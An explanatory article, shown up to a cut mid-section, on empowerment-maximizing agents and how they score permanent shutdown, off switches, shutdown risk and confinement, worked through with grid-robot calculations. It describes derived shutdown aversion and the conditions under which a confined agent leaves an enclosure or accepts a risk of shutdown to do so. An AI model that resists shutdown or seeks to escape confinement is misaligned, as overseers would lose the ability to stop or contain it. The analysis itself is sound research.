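# How Empowerment-Maximizing Agents Value Shutdown, Confinement and Monitoring

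## What empowerment measures and how an agent acts on it

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent can influence what it will sense later. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Its empowerment at any moment depends on what its body can do, what its sensors can register and what its surroundings permit. The calculation does not use any task, reward or goal. Researchers have used the measure to evolve sensors in simulation and to guide artificial agents that have no assigned task.

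An agent that only maximizes its empowerment still ranks situations, including being switched off, confined, or watched by someone who can block its moves. Each of these changes what the agent can bring about or what it can tell apart afterwards, so each has an empowerment score, and the agent acts on those scores. Depending on the details of how empowerment is defined, the agent might avoid a loss of options no matter what it could gain elsewhere, or it might accept the loss if a better position elsewhere makes up for it.

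### Keeping options open

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function, a rule that tells the system which situations are better, for each system and task. The three researchers wanted a single function that would apply to any body in any environment and that an agent could work out from local knowledge. Their slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Empowerment*, which they published the same year, listed some of the specific measures that such a function would have to unify: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's standing in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. More sugar gives the bacterium more time to move somewhere else, and more money lets a person do more things. Players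 of the board game Othello had similarly begun to count mobility, the number of moves open to them, as an advantage in itself.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of early work on the idea, gives a more everyday example. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they do not decide this by comparing possible lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues call the underlying quality preparedness and treat its link to survival as a hypothesis. As a limitation, they note that an empowerment maximizer will not go somewhere that offers few options, even if its designer wants it to.

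### From a loop to a formula

In the formal version, the agent and the world form a loop. At time t the agent has a sensor reading, Sₜ, and takes an action, Aₜ. The action changes the rest of the world, R, which produces the next reading, Sₜ₊₁. R covers everything that is neither sensor nor actuator, including walls, other people and most of the agent's own body. To measure how much the actions matter, Klyubin and colleagues treated the path from actions to later readings as a communication channel. The agent is both sender and receiver, because it sends by acting and receives by sensing.

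Information theory expresses uncertainty as entropy, in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair choice among eight outcomes has 3. The mutual information between a sent signal X and a received signal Y is the part of the uncertainty about Y that disappears once one knows X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

In this formula p(y|x) describes the channel, the chance of receiving y when the sender transmits x, while p(x) describes the sender's habits. Mutual information depends on both. Take a lamp with a working switch. Someone who leaves the switch up or down with equal odds transmits 1 bit through the lamp. Someone who leaves it up nine times in ten transmits only 0.47 bits, although the wiring is the same. Channel capacity removes the sender's habits from the result by trying all of them and keeping the best value:

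C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The lamp's capacity is 1 bit no matter who uses it. If a fault makes the lamp show the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity drops to 0.53 bits, and using the lamp differently cannot raise it.

Empowerment is this capacity for the channel that runs from the agent's actions to its own later readings. For a horizon of n steps, starting from a state r of the world,

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Sₙ | r)

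where Sₙ is the reading after the last action. The agent fixes the whole sequence before the first move. This is the open-loop version; in closed-loop versions later actions can respond to what the agent senses on the way. Only the final reading counts, a choice that Klyubin and colleagues made for simplicity.

To compute the score, an agent needs a forward model, p(s|a,r), which predicts what it will sense after each possible sequence of actions. Salge and Polani (2017) point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that this model only has to relate the agent's current situation and actions to the readings that follow shortly afterwards. It need not describe the whole environment.

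Empowerment does not depend on what the agent usually does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the procedure for measuring it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment does depend heavily on what the agent can perceive. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce two different readings has 1 bit of empowerment, or two options, where an option is an outcome the agent can bring about and tell apart from others. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one option if the sensor registers only which page is open, and as two if it also registers which hand was used.

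### Counting outcomes

In a world without chance the formula reduces to a count, and Salge and colleagues give the short proof. If every action sequence leads to exactly one reading, then knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading. H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the readings. Over N possible readings entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and its value is then log₂ N. The agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and giving each of those sequences probability 1/N. So

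E = log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes.

A small robot on an unbounded grid of square cells illustrates the count. At each step it moves one cell north, south, east or west, or it waits, and its only sensor reports its position. The set-up comes from the first of the 2005 papers. The robot's figures are hand counts, not experimental measurements.

In n steps the robot can reach every cell at most n moves away, since it can use any spare steps to wait. Four cells are exactly one move away, eight are exactly two away, and 4k are exactly k away. Including its own cell, the robot can therefore reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

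| Horizon n | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

The logarithm compresses large differences. Going from five steps to ten more than triples the number of places the robot can reach but raises its score by less than 2 bits. Halving the number of outcomes always lowers the score by exactly 1 bit, whether the agent started with two outcomes or two million.

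The two-step row also shows the effect of maximization. Five of the 25 sequences bring the robot back to where it began, while only one takes it two cells due north, so a robot that picked sequences uniformly at random would reach some of the 13 cells more often than others and transmit 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it would have to favour the sequences with rare endings until all 13 cells were equally likely. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states generally that the maximizing distribution yields uniform end states, which uniform choice among actions does not normally do.

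An object on the floor can make empowerment vary from place to place. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in one cell and computed five-step empowerment around it. When the box was fixed, empowerment fell from 5.93 bits far away to 5.86 beside it, because the robot could reach 58 cells instead of 61. It could not enter the box's cell, and the detour around the box put the two farthest cells directly behind it out of reach. When the robot could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment rose near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot could end in the same cell with the box in different positions. When the robot could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as on an empty floor.

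Empowerment gives every outcome equal weight, including outcomes nobody would want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a machine built to maximize a person's empowerment can therefore choose an interface that gives the person wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have, instead of one that would let them attain all of those goals.

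The score also does not reward finding things out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes dark, or it can forgo the answer and keep the display, whose digits respond to the buttons it presses. An empowerment maximizer always keeps the display, which is worth 1 bit at every step when the agent senses it. Knowing about the alarm is worth nothing because no button affects the alarm.

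### Scoring a state and choosing an action

An empowerment-maximizing agent uses the distribution that attains the maximum in the formula only to compute a number for each state, as Salge and Polani stress, and then picks actions that lead to states with high numbers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this distribution a device for scoring the state, as opposed to a model of behaviour. One could mistake it for the agent's plan, since the maximum ranges over ways of acting. Klyubin and colleagues themselves allowed a reading close to this in 2005, when they described it as the distribution an agent should follow to put the most information into its sensors.

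The usual method is greedy. For each action open to it, the agent predicts the next state, computes the n-step empowerment of that state, and takes the action with the best result. Where chance plays a part it averages over the possible next states:

a* = the action a that maximizes Σ p(s′|a) Eₙ(s′)

In this field, saying that such an agent prefers one state to another means that the first has the higher score. The greedy agent compares the states it can reach in one step, scores each by looking n steps further, and moves to the one with the highest score. It can therefore settle on a local peak when a higher one is just out of range. An agent could instead compute the score of every state and plan a route to the highest-scoring one, but Salge and Polani consider that infeasible in general.

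They use a cliff to illustrate the difference between scoring and acting. An agent might prefer a state where it can jump off the cliff, yet never jump, because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) also notes that the distribution that attains capacity may include many action sequences with bad outcomes, but the agent does not act on that distribution.

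When the grid robot stands on the last row of cells before a drop to the east, one step can lead to five outcomes: its own cell, three neighbouring cells and the bottom of the cliff. Its one-step empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits, the same as on open floor. A railing would leave four outcomes and 2 bits, because a move east would end in the same cell as waiting, so being able to go over the edge adds 0.32 bits. If the robot would land in a cleft where it could only wait or shuffle to one side, the bottom would have two outcomes and score 1 bit. The greedy rule would then never select the drop, because every other action leads to a cell that scores 2.32 bits. However, the capacity-attaining distribution gives all five outcomes equal probability, so a robot that acted on it would go over the edge one time in five.

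Salge and Polani say this depends on the agent's forward model and on noise. The model must correctly predict what happens beyond the edge; a robot whose model predicted more floor there would have no reason to stop. If noise makes the agent's footing uncertain, the chance of an accidental fall lowers the expected score of standing at the edge, so the agent keeps slightly away from it.

Greedy scoring can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top, a standard test in control engineering. At each step the controller pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, choosing the push that led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment, computed from the pole's angle alone. It kept the pole upright without being instructed to, because a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the cart does,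 while a nearly vertical one can still be moved to many different angles. Some leaning positions in which the pole was already swinging back scored up to 0.07 bits higher than the upright one, but the controller could not reach and hold them.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, the information that actually passes from its choices to later states under the policy it follows. In the paper's example, a hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where all the trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment sets off down the trails, a different one each time.

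The same division appears in trained systems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move to high-scoring states and a separate set of skills to estimate the scores, using a closed-loop, discounted form of the measure. In a simulated arena where the score covered only a ball's position, the first policy walked a four-legged robot to the ball, and the skills then kicked it in various directions. With a gripper and three blocks, the first policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and held it there. In Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without outside reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of self-motivated exploration. However, the designers partly determined what the agent pursued by limiting the score to the contents of its inventory.

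On the open floor, every cell scores 5.93 bits at five steps, so the robot's five actions tie under the greedy rule. The robot would wander if its designer broke ties at random, as one of the simulations in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) does, and would stand still if the designer broke them in favour of waiting. The rule steers the robot toward or away from something only when a feature of its surroundings gives some cells higher scores than others.

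## The switched-off agent

Permanent shutdown is an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. If someone cuts the grid robot's power for good, all 3,125 of its five-step action sequences end in the same reading, so N is 1 and the score is log₂ 1 = 0. A longer horizon adds sequences but no new outcomes, so the score is zero for every n. Because the robot computes nothing once it is off, this score can affect its behaviour only before shutdown, when it compares its possible next states.

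The general formula gives the same result. Empowerment is the largest achievable value of H(S) − H(S|A). If commands have no effect, the reading has the same distribution after every sequence, so knowing the sequence removes no uncertainty and the difference is zero however the agent chooses its actions. Conversely, if two sequences led to different distributions of readings, an agent that chose between them by flipping a coin would transmit some information. Empowerment is therefore zero only when the agent's choices make no difference to what it will sense.

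No state can have empowerment below 0 bits. Empowerment is the maximum information an agent can transmit through its choice of action sequence, and the agent can always transmit 0 bits by committing to a single sequence.

### Death aversion without a penalty

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues wrote that vanishing empowerment is "equivalent to the agent's death" and that maximizing empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. This claim was part of their hypothesis that evolution produces organisms that, without a specific goal, behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment. The argument for an artificial agent doesn't depend on that hypothesis. If being off scores zero and some other action leads to a state that scores more, an agent following the greedy rule never selects an action that is certain to switch it off.

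Reward-maximizing agents do not automatically have this property. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable agent that can learn any computable environment. They defined death as either the environment ceasing to send the agent observations and rewards, or the agent entering a state in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. The two definitions produce the same behaviour if the reward in the death state is zero. They proved that a version of the agent that already knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are never negative, provided some action has a value other than zero. The same agent seeks certain death when all rewards are negative, so moving the reward range to between −1 and 0 is enough to make a self-preserving agent suicidal.

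An empowerment score cannot be negative, so an agent that maximizes only empowerment is always on the self-preserving side of this result. The formula fixes the value of being off at the minimum, so the designer does not choose it. A designer could change this by adding a penalty for running. Suppose the grid robot added up its five-step score over time, with 6 bits subtracted for each step it ran, and both the scoring and the penalty stopped at shutdown. On the open floor, its total would fall by 0.07 bits at every step, so it would do better switched off.

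In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an empowerment maximizer in a simulated world of blocks, loosely based on Minecraft and crossed by a stream of lava. The agent died if it stood next to lava, after which its move commands no longer moved it. Using a complete and correct model of the world, it scored each state by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different locations where it ended up. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, and it never touched the lava. Salge, Glackin and Polani concluded that it avoided dying because death would have reduced its influence, "not as a result of an external penalty".

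In another of their worlds, the lava spread from one corner every five turns. The agent did not react at first, because the early flow cut off very few locations. It started to respond at around turn 10, when its estimates of how many locations it could reach began to fall. In some runs it ended up on an island in the lava, in others in tunnels underground or behind a dam and trench. Because the agent was responding to the number of locations it stood to lose, a mortal danger that had cut off only a few had little effect on it.

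Ji and colleagues trained an agent in Crafter that learned survival behaviour without any reward for staying alive. It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. They also left health out of the score, since an agent can show control over its health by lowering it. Death still mattered because a dead agent has no control over its inventory. Another agent, rewarded only for survival (1 for each step until the end of the game), learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. Ji and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with single training runs.

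### Keeping a pole upright

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, used zero empowerment to represent the "death" of a mechanical system. They were considering control problems in which the aim is to keep something going for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole.

Jung and colleagues simulated a pole with a motor at one end. The pole started hanging straight down, and the motor was too weak to lift it in one movement, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Every 0.2 seconds the controller chose one of five torques by the greedy rule, using three-step empowerment, which meant comparing 5³ = 125 torque sequences for each possible next state. They had to add a little random noise to the model. Without it, nearly every sequence would end at a slightly different angle or speed, and almost every state would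 get the maximum score of log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits.

The controller swung the pole up and kept it there for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues then computed the best possible behaviour for a controller given the goal of raising the pole as fast as possible and holding it upright. The two controllers moved the pole in nearly the same way, even though the empowerment controller had no goal and looked only a few steps ahead.

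In a further experiment, the controller had to learn the physics from its own movements. It settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that was given the explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. Measured against that goal, the empowerment controller ended up performing somewhat worse, at about 56 against 78 for RMAX. RMAX was slower partly because it also had to learn where the goal was, and because it used a grid, while the empowerment controller used a smooth statistical model that generalizes from few samples.

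These results show a controller moving towards high empowerment, but they do not show it avoiding zero empowerment. A hanging pole still has some empowerment because the motor can swing it. The bicycle that Jung and colleagues simulated is a better test. Once it leaned more than 12 degrees to either side, it counted as fallen and no action could change its state again, so its empowerment was zero. Using three-step empowerment, the rider kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll speeds, and many of the falls were unavoidable.

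In the older cart-and-pole simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment also drops abruptly to exactly zero, before the pole has fallen. This happens once the pole tilts past a critical angle, because no sequence of ten pushes can then change where it ends up. The pushes would still move the cart, but the score covers only the pole's angle.

Jung and colleagues attribute the good match between empowerment and the usual goals to their choice of "survival-type scenarios". If the task were to hold the pole at an oblique angle, maximizing empowerment would not accomplish it. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that an empowerment maximizer tends to avoid failure when failure means losing control.

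### Other conditions that score zero

A switched-off agent has zero empowerment, but an agent can also have zero empowerment while it is on. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) states that every action from a terminal state leads to the same state, which is "a sufficient condition for zero empowerment". The grid robot can meet this condition in ways other than being switched off. The table gives hand calculations for a horizon of five steps.

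| Condition of the robot | Uncertainty about its final reading (bits) | Uncertainty left once its actions are known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paralysed: program and sensor work, motors do not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed in one cell: motors work, every move hits a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered: lands on one of 61 cells at random, whatever it does | 5.93 | 5.93 | 0 |

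The scattered robot's readings vary as much as those of a free robot that visits all 61 cells equally often, but none of the variation comes from its own choices.

In the lava experiments, death meant only that move commands no longer moved the agent, so avoiding death was the same as avoiding paralysis. Equating noise with paralysis also has a precedent in Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which Salge and colleagues cite. According to that work, people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random outcomes or none.

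Whether the score captures being off depends on what one wants to predict. It is adequate for a choice between shutdown and a working state with some options left, because any positive number beats zero. It gives no answer when the choice is between shutdown and one of the other rows. A robot that had to pick between permanent paralysis and permanent shutdown would face an exact tie, and whatever rule its designer had written for breaking ties would settle the matter. A robot with no way out of a sealed cell would have no reason to resist being switched off. Most people would see a large difference between a machine that still perceives and computes and one that does not, but empowerment gives no value to perceiving or computing as such. "Aversion to helplessness" would be a more accurate name for the drive than "death aversion". (All of this concerns permanent conditions. A pause can score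 above zero if the horizon extends past it.)

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes empowerment as a local function and remarks that "death itself does not impact this function". This remark and the claim that zero empowerment is equivalent to death can both be true. The formula has no term for death, so death changes the score only when the agent's forward model predicts that some action sequences within the horizon will leave it without influence. If the model omits this, or the danger lies beyond the horizon, the agent's score is the same as if it could not die.

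*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects on physical grounds to modelling death as an absorbing state with zero entropy. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its environment breaks down, and disorder increases. The paper directs this objection at agents that maximize occupancy, a relative of empowerment in which an agent seeks variety in its own actions and states. It argues that such agents should find death attractive unless they start out distinguishing themselves from their environment.

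The objection applies much less to empowerment, because the formula subtracts any disorder that the agent did not choose, as it does for the scattered robot in the table. The same subtraction that keeps empowerment from distinguishing noise from shutdown also keeps disintegration from scoring highly.

A smaller difficulty is that the formula needs a sensor reading, and a robot that has fallen apart has no sensor. The simplest convention is to treat "no reading" as one more possible value of S. If S is certain to take that value whatever the robot does, the score is again zero, in line with the equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved for reward.

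### Three relations to an off switch

More empowerment does not always make an agent safer from shutdown, because the ability to switch itself off is also an option. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* claims that higher empowerment corresponds "in expectation" to a greater capacity to avoid death, which may hold on average but fails in this important case. Being off, being able to turn oneself off, and being at risk of shutdown by someone else have three different scores. The table again gives hand calculations.

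| Situation of the grid robot | n = 1 (bits) | n = 5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | 2.32 | 5.93 |
| Already off for good | 0 | 0 |
| Carries its own off button | 2.58 | 5.95 |
| Visible shutdown with probability 0.1, whatever it does | 2.09 | 5.34 |

**The robot's own button.** A button on the robot's casing that switches it off for good gives it a sixth action. If "off" counts as a reading different from every position, the robot has six distinguishable outcomes at one step instead of five, and its score rises from log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to log₂ 6 = 2.58. At five steps, the button adds one outcome to 61, which raises the score by only 0.02 bits. If the reading also shows where the robot stopped, the score rises to 6.67 bits, because the robot can make up to four moves before pressing the button, which gives 41 places to be off in and 102 outcomes altogether. If the sensor reports only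 position, an off robot looks the same as a waiting one, and the button adds nothing. Which case applies depends partly on whether the switch cuts only the motors or halts the program as well.

The robot never presses the button, just as it never stepped off the cliff, because pressing leads to a state that scores zero, while every other action leads to one that scores 2.58. It would not disable the button either, since it would lose 0.26 bits by doing so. If the button were set into the floor of a single cell, a robot with a one-step horizon that came within one move of that cell would go there and stay, without ever pressing the button.

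Jung and colleagues report two results that fit this. In a standard test problem, a simulated taxi carries passengers around a small grid. With a passenger on board, the taxi's three-step empowerment rises near the passenger's destination, because a delivery ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre of the grid. The delivery causes a restart rather than a shutdown, but empowerment rises for the same reason, which is that the taxi can reach one more distinguishable outcome.

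The other example has three states, one of them dead, and two actions. The published values imply that from one of the live states, 31 of the 32 five-action sequences end in the dead state. If the agent chose sequences uniformly at random, it would transmit only about 0.2 bits. Its empowerment is still 1 bit at every listed horizon, because it can choose between dying and not dying. Channel capacity does not depend on how many sequences lead to death, as long as one distinguishable alternative remains.

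One could remove such options from the count. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. In their block world, an agent that could not climb usually stayed on the surface because it could not have come back up from a hole, yet its score included all the places it could have reached by digging. The variant would exclude those places, and it would give the grid robot's off button no value.

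Now suppose that the robot has no button and someone else controls its switch. With probability q, the robot is off by the final reading, regardless of what it does. Suppose also that the shutdown is visible, so "off" is a distinct reading. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, in which the signal either arrives intact or is replaced by a mark showing that it was lost.

Write S for the reading the robot would have had without any shutdown and S′ for the reading with the risk included. The uncertainty about S′ has two parts. The first is whether the shutdown happens, which has the entropy h(q) of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The second is which ordinary reading appears if it does not happen, and this arises only a fraction 1 − q of the time. So

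H(S′) = h(q) + (1 − q) H(S)

Knowing the robot's actions does not help to predict the shutdown, because q is the same for all of them. It reduces only the second part:

H(S′|A) = h(q) + (1 − q) H(S|A)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h(q) and leaves

I(A;S′) = (1 − q) I(A;S)

This is true for every way of choosing actions, so the choice that maximizes one side also maximizes the other, and

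E′ = (1 − q) E

With q = 0.1, the five-step score falls from 5.93 bits to 0.9 × 5.93 = 5.34 bits. The derivation assumes that the robot's actions don't affect q and that the shutdown is visible. If the robot's actions did affect q, the shutdown would carry information about them and h(q) would not cancel. The score would fall further if the shutdown were hidden. For one step with q = 0.1, it is 2.09 bits when the shutdown is visible, but 1.92 bits when a switched-off robot gives the same reading as one that has waited in its starting cell.

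The greedy rule produces the same factor when shutdown might come on the next step, because the average of E with probability 1 − q and zero with probability q is (1 − q)E. Either way, the loss is proportional to the risk, with no further penalty for permanence. A robot on the open floor, with 61 distinguishable outcomes, would therefore accept a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown on the way to a place that scored more than 5.93 / 0.9 = 6.59 bits, which means at least 97 outcomes. For an even chance of shutdown, the place would need to have more than 61², or 3,721, outcomes.

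## The confined agent

A confined agent keeps running and its commands still work, but it can reach and tell apart fewer outcomes. In the extreme case, the robot sealed in a single cell has zero empowerment. A larger enclosure leaves several outcomes available, so empowerment falls but stays above zero.

Salge and colleagues begin their 2013 survey by asking, among other things, whether one would rather be imprisoned or free. They suggest that people agree they would rather be free. Whether an empowerment-maximizing agent would also prefer freedom depends on what it can sense and how predictable the outside world is.

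### A room of nine cells

Suppose the grid robot stands at the centre of a closed room, three cells by three, with walls along the edges of the cells. Its motors work and its sensor still reports its position. Every cell is at most two moves away, so the robot can be in any of the nine after five steps. Its score is therefore log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. On the open floor it could be in any of 61 cells and would score 5.93 bits. The walls remove 85 per cent of the cells it can reach but only 47 per cent of its score. The other cells in the room also score 3.17 bits, because even opposite corners are only four moves apart, so the robot has no reason to prefer one part of the room to another.

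Under the greedy rule, the robot weighs this loss against other risks. Suppose a hatch leads from the room to the open floor, but going through it carries some chance of permanent shutdown. Staying in the room's nine cells gives the robot log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If the chance of shutdown is 46 per cent, going through the hatch gives an average of 0.54 × 5.93 = 3.20 bits, so the robot goes. At 47 per cent, the average is 3.14 bits, so it stays.

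A safe exit is a simpler case. If someone opens a door in the middle of one wall, the robot at the centre can reach 18 cells outside as well as the nine inside, and its score rises to log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. It can reach 40 cells from the cell next to the door, 57 from just outside it, 60 from one cell further on and 61 after that. Because the score rises with each of these steps, a greedy robot walks out, although nobody gave it the goal of leaving.

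An agent can be badly confined even when no door is locked. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment throughout a ten-by-ten maze in which every cell can be reached from every other. The scores ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst place, with 11 cells reachable in five steps, to 5.52 bits in the best, with 46. The worst place scored only about 0.3 bits more than the closed room.

### What the agent cannot sense

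Walls lower the empowerment score only through their effect on later sensor readings. In the box experiments of Klyubin and colleagues, a pushable box raised the score only when the agent could sense where the box was. Salge and colleagues point out that the extra sensor only lets the agent distinguish states of the world that it could already bring about. If someone took the box away, an agent that could sense it would lose up to 1.86 bits, while an agent that could not would lose nothing.

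A fixed box lowered the empowerment scores around it by the same amount whether or not the sensor reported the box, because the box changed the positions that the agent could sense itself reaching. Walls therefore lower an agent's empowerment equally whether or not it can sense them. Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent without a box sensor could infer from the change in reachable positions that something in its world was different.

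Sensing a box's position was valuable only when the agent could change that position, so sensing the fixed box was useless. Likewise, a window in the robot's room would add nothing to the robot's score if it showed only things the robot could not influence. If someone outside reacted to the robot's movements, the window would add options, because the robot could then choose what it saw.

How much empowerment the robot loses in the nine-cell room depends a good deal on its sensor. The table gives hand counts at five steps, with the robot at the centre of the room or at the same spot on the open floor.

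| What the robot senses | Open floor (bits) | Closed room (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Its position | 5.93 | 3.17 |
| Its position within the nine cells, and "elsewhere" for any other cell | 3.32 | 3.17 |
| The colour of the tile under it, with nine colours repeating every three cells | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, everything outside the room counts as a single outcome, and the walls reduce the robot's empowerment by 0.15 bits. In the third row, the walls make no difference, because the free robot can roam over 61 cells but always ends on one of nine colours, and the room contains all nine. In the last row, the robot is free to move but has no empowerment, so by this measure a blindfold leaves it with less empowerment than a locked room does.

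This follows from a deliberate choice by Klyubin and colleagues, who in their second paper of 2005 defined what an agent does solely by what it perceives. Control visible only from a "god's eye view" does not count. They give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, they will never know they have this control, and it adds nothing to their empowerment.

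Under the same definition, a confined robot can score as high as a free one if it has enough other things to control. Suppose someone connects the sealed robot's motor commands and position sensor to a simulation of the open floor. The robot can now bring about 61 different readings in five steps, so it scores 5.93 bits, the same as if it were free. A simple display would also be enough. If the nine-cell room had a display with seven pictures, and the robot could select any picture in one step from wherever it stood, it could bring about 9 × 7 = 63 combinations of position and picture. It would score 5.98 bits, slightly more than on a bare open floor.

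A robot in such a room would have no reason to trade places with a free one, but it would still gain from a way out. If the door is open and the display is visible only from inside, the robot at the centre has 63 outcomes in the room and 18 beyond it, for a total of 81, or 6.34 bits. The confined robot is no worse off only when compared with a free robot that lacks the display. An agent whose forward model includes an exit will count any distinguishable outcomes the exit adds.

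Designers can also choose which sensor readings count toward an agent's empowerment. Salge and colleagues' block-world agents made predictions from the full state of their world, but their empowerment score covered only their location. A designer could similarly let a confined agent, or a program with limited access to a computer system, observe the outside in detail but leave those observations out of the score. The agent could then predict outside events, and its inability to affect them would not lower its empowerment.

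### A quiet room and a noisy world

Klyubin and colleagues named two ways for an agent to raise its empowerment: changing its sensors and actuators, or moving to a less noisy part of the world. An enclosure can be less noisy than the space outside it. Suppose the robot's positioning signal is reliable inside the room, but outside it fails at random half the time, and the sensor then returns a blank. By the erasure formula, the robot's empowerment on the open floor is 0.5 × 5.93 = 2.97 bits, less than the 3.17 bits it has in the room, so it would choose being locked in over being locked out.

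With an open door, the robot would do neither. It could then use both the quiet cells and the noisy ones. In information theory, if two channels never produce the same reading and the sender can choose which to use, a channel of capacity C counts as 2^C noiseless outcomes, and the two counts are added. Half the readings outside are lost, so M outside cells count as √M outcomes. At the centre of the room the robot therefore has 9 + √18, or about 13.2, outcomes, which gives 3.73 bits. The score peaks at 9 + √51 outcomes, or 4.01 bits, two cells outside the door, where the robot can reach 51 noisy cells and can still get back to every cell of the room within five steps. A greedy robot would wait at that spot.

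All these figures assume that the robot knows where it starts. Removing that assumption can favour the room far more strongly. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an infinite grid that does not know its coordinates. It cannot predict what its position sensor will show after any sequence of moves, so it has no empowerment. In the nine-cell room, the walls stop the robot, so two moves west followed by two moves north end in the north-west corner from any starting cell. With five moves, a lost robot can be certain of reaching whichever of the eight cells along the walls it chooses. Its empowerment is therefore at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits, almost as much as if it knew where it started.

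*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) provides experimental evidence on noise, though its simulation contained no enclosure. The simulation placed two disc-shaped agents on a flat surface, where each accelerated constantly and could choose only how sharply to turn. The second agent steered at random in one version, moved straight in another and stayed still in a third. The first agent could predict the second in every version except the random one.

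For many starting positions, the simulation ran 625 four-step steering sequences ten times each to estimate how much the first agent's choices affected its own final position and velocity. The score was constant where the agents could not meet, but where they could collide, it was substantially lower with the randomly steering agent than with the other two. An immovable obstacle in the same place lowered the score less, so the loss came more from the other agent's unpredictability than from its being in the way. This supports the premise that noise makes a place less attractive to an empowerment maximizer, although the simulated agent had no quiet room to retreat to.

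Salge and Polani note that uncertainty about an outcome lowers empowerment by the same amount whether it comes from randomness in the world or from the agent's ignorance of how the world works. An agent that learned its forward model entirely inside a box could therefore score an orderly outside world as if it were chaotic, and prefer the box until its model improved.

### Corridors and narrow passages

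Researchers have seen aversion to tight places in both simulated and physical agents. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a non-player character (NPC), a figure controlled by the computer, that accompanies the player of a dungeon game. The player, the companion and their enemies took turns, and each could move one cell, shoot or wait. The companion sensed its own position, direction and health and any figures within two cells, and it looked two steps ahead.

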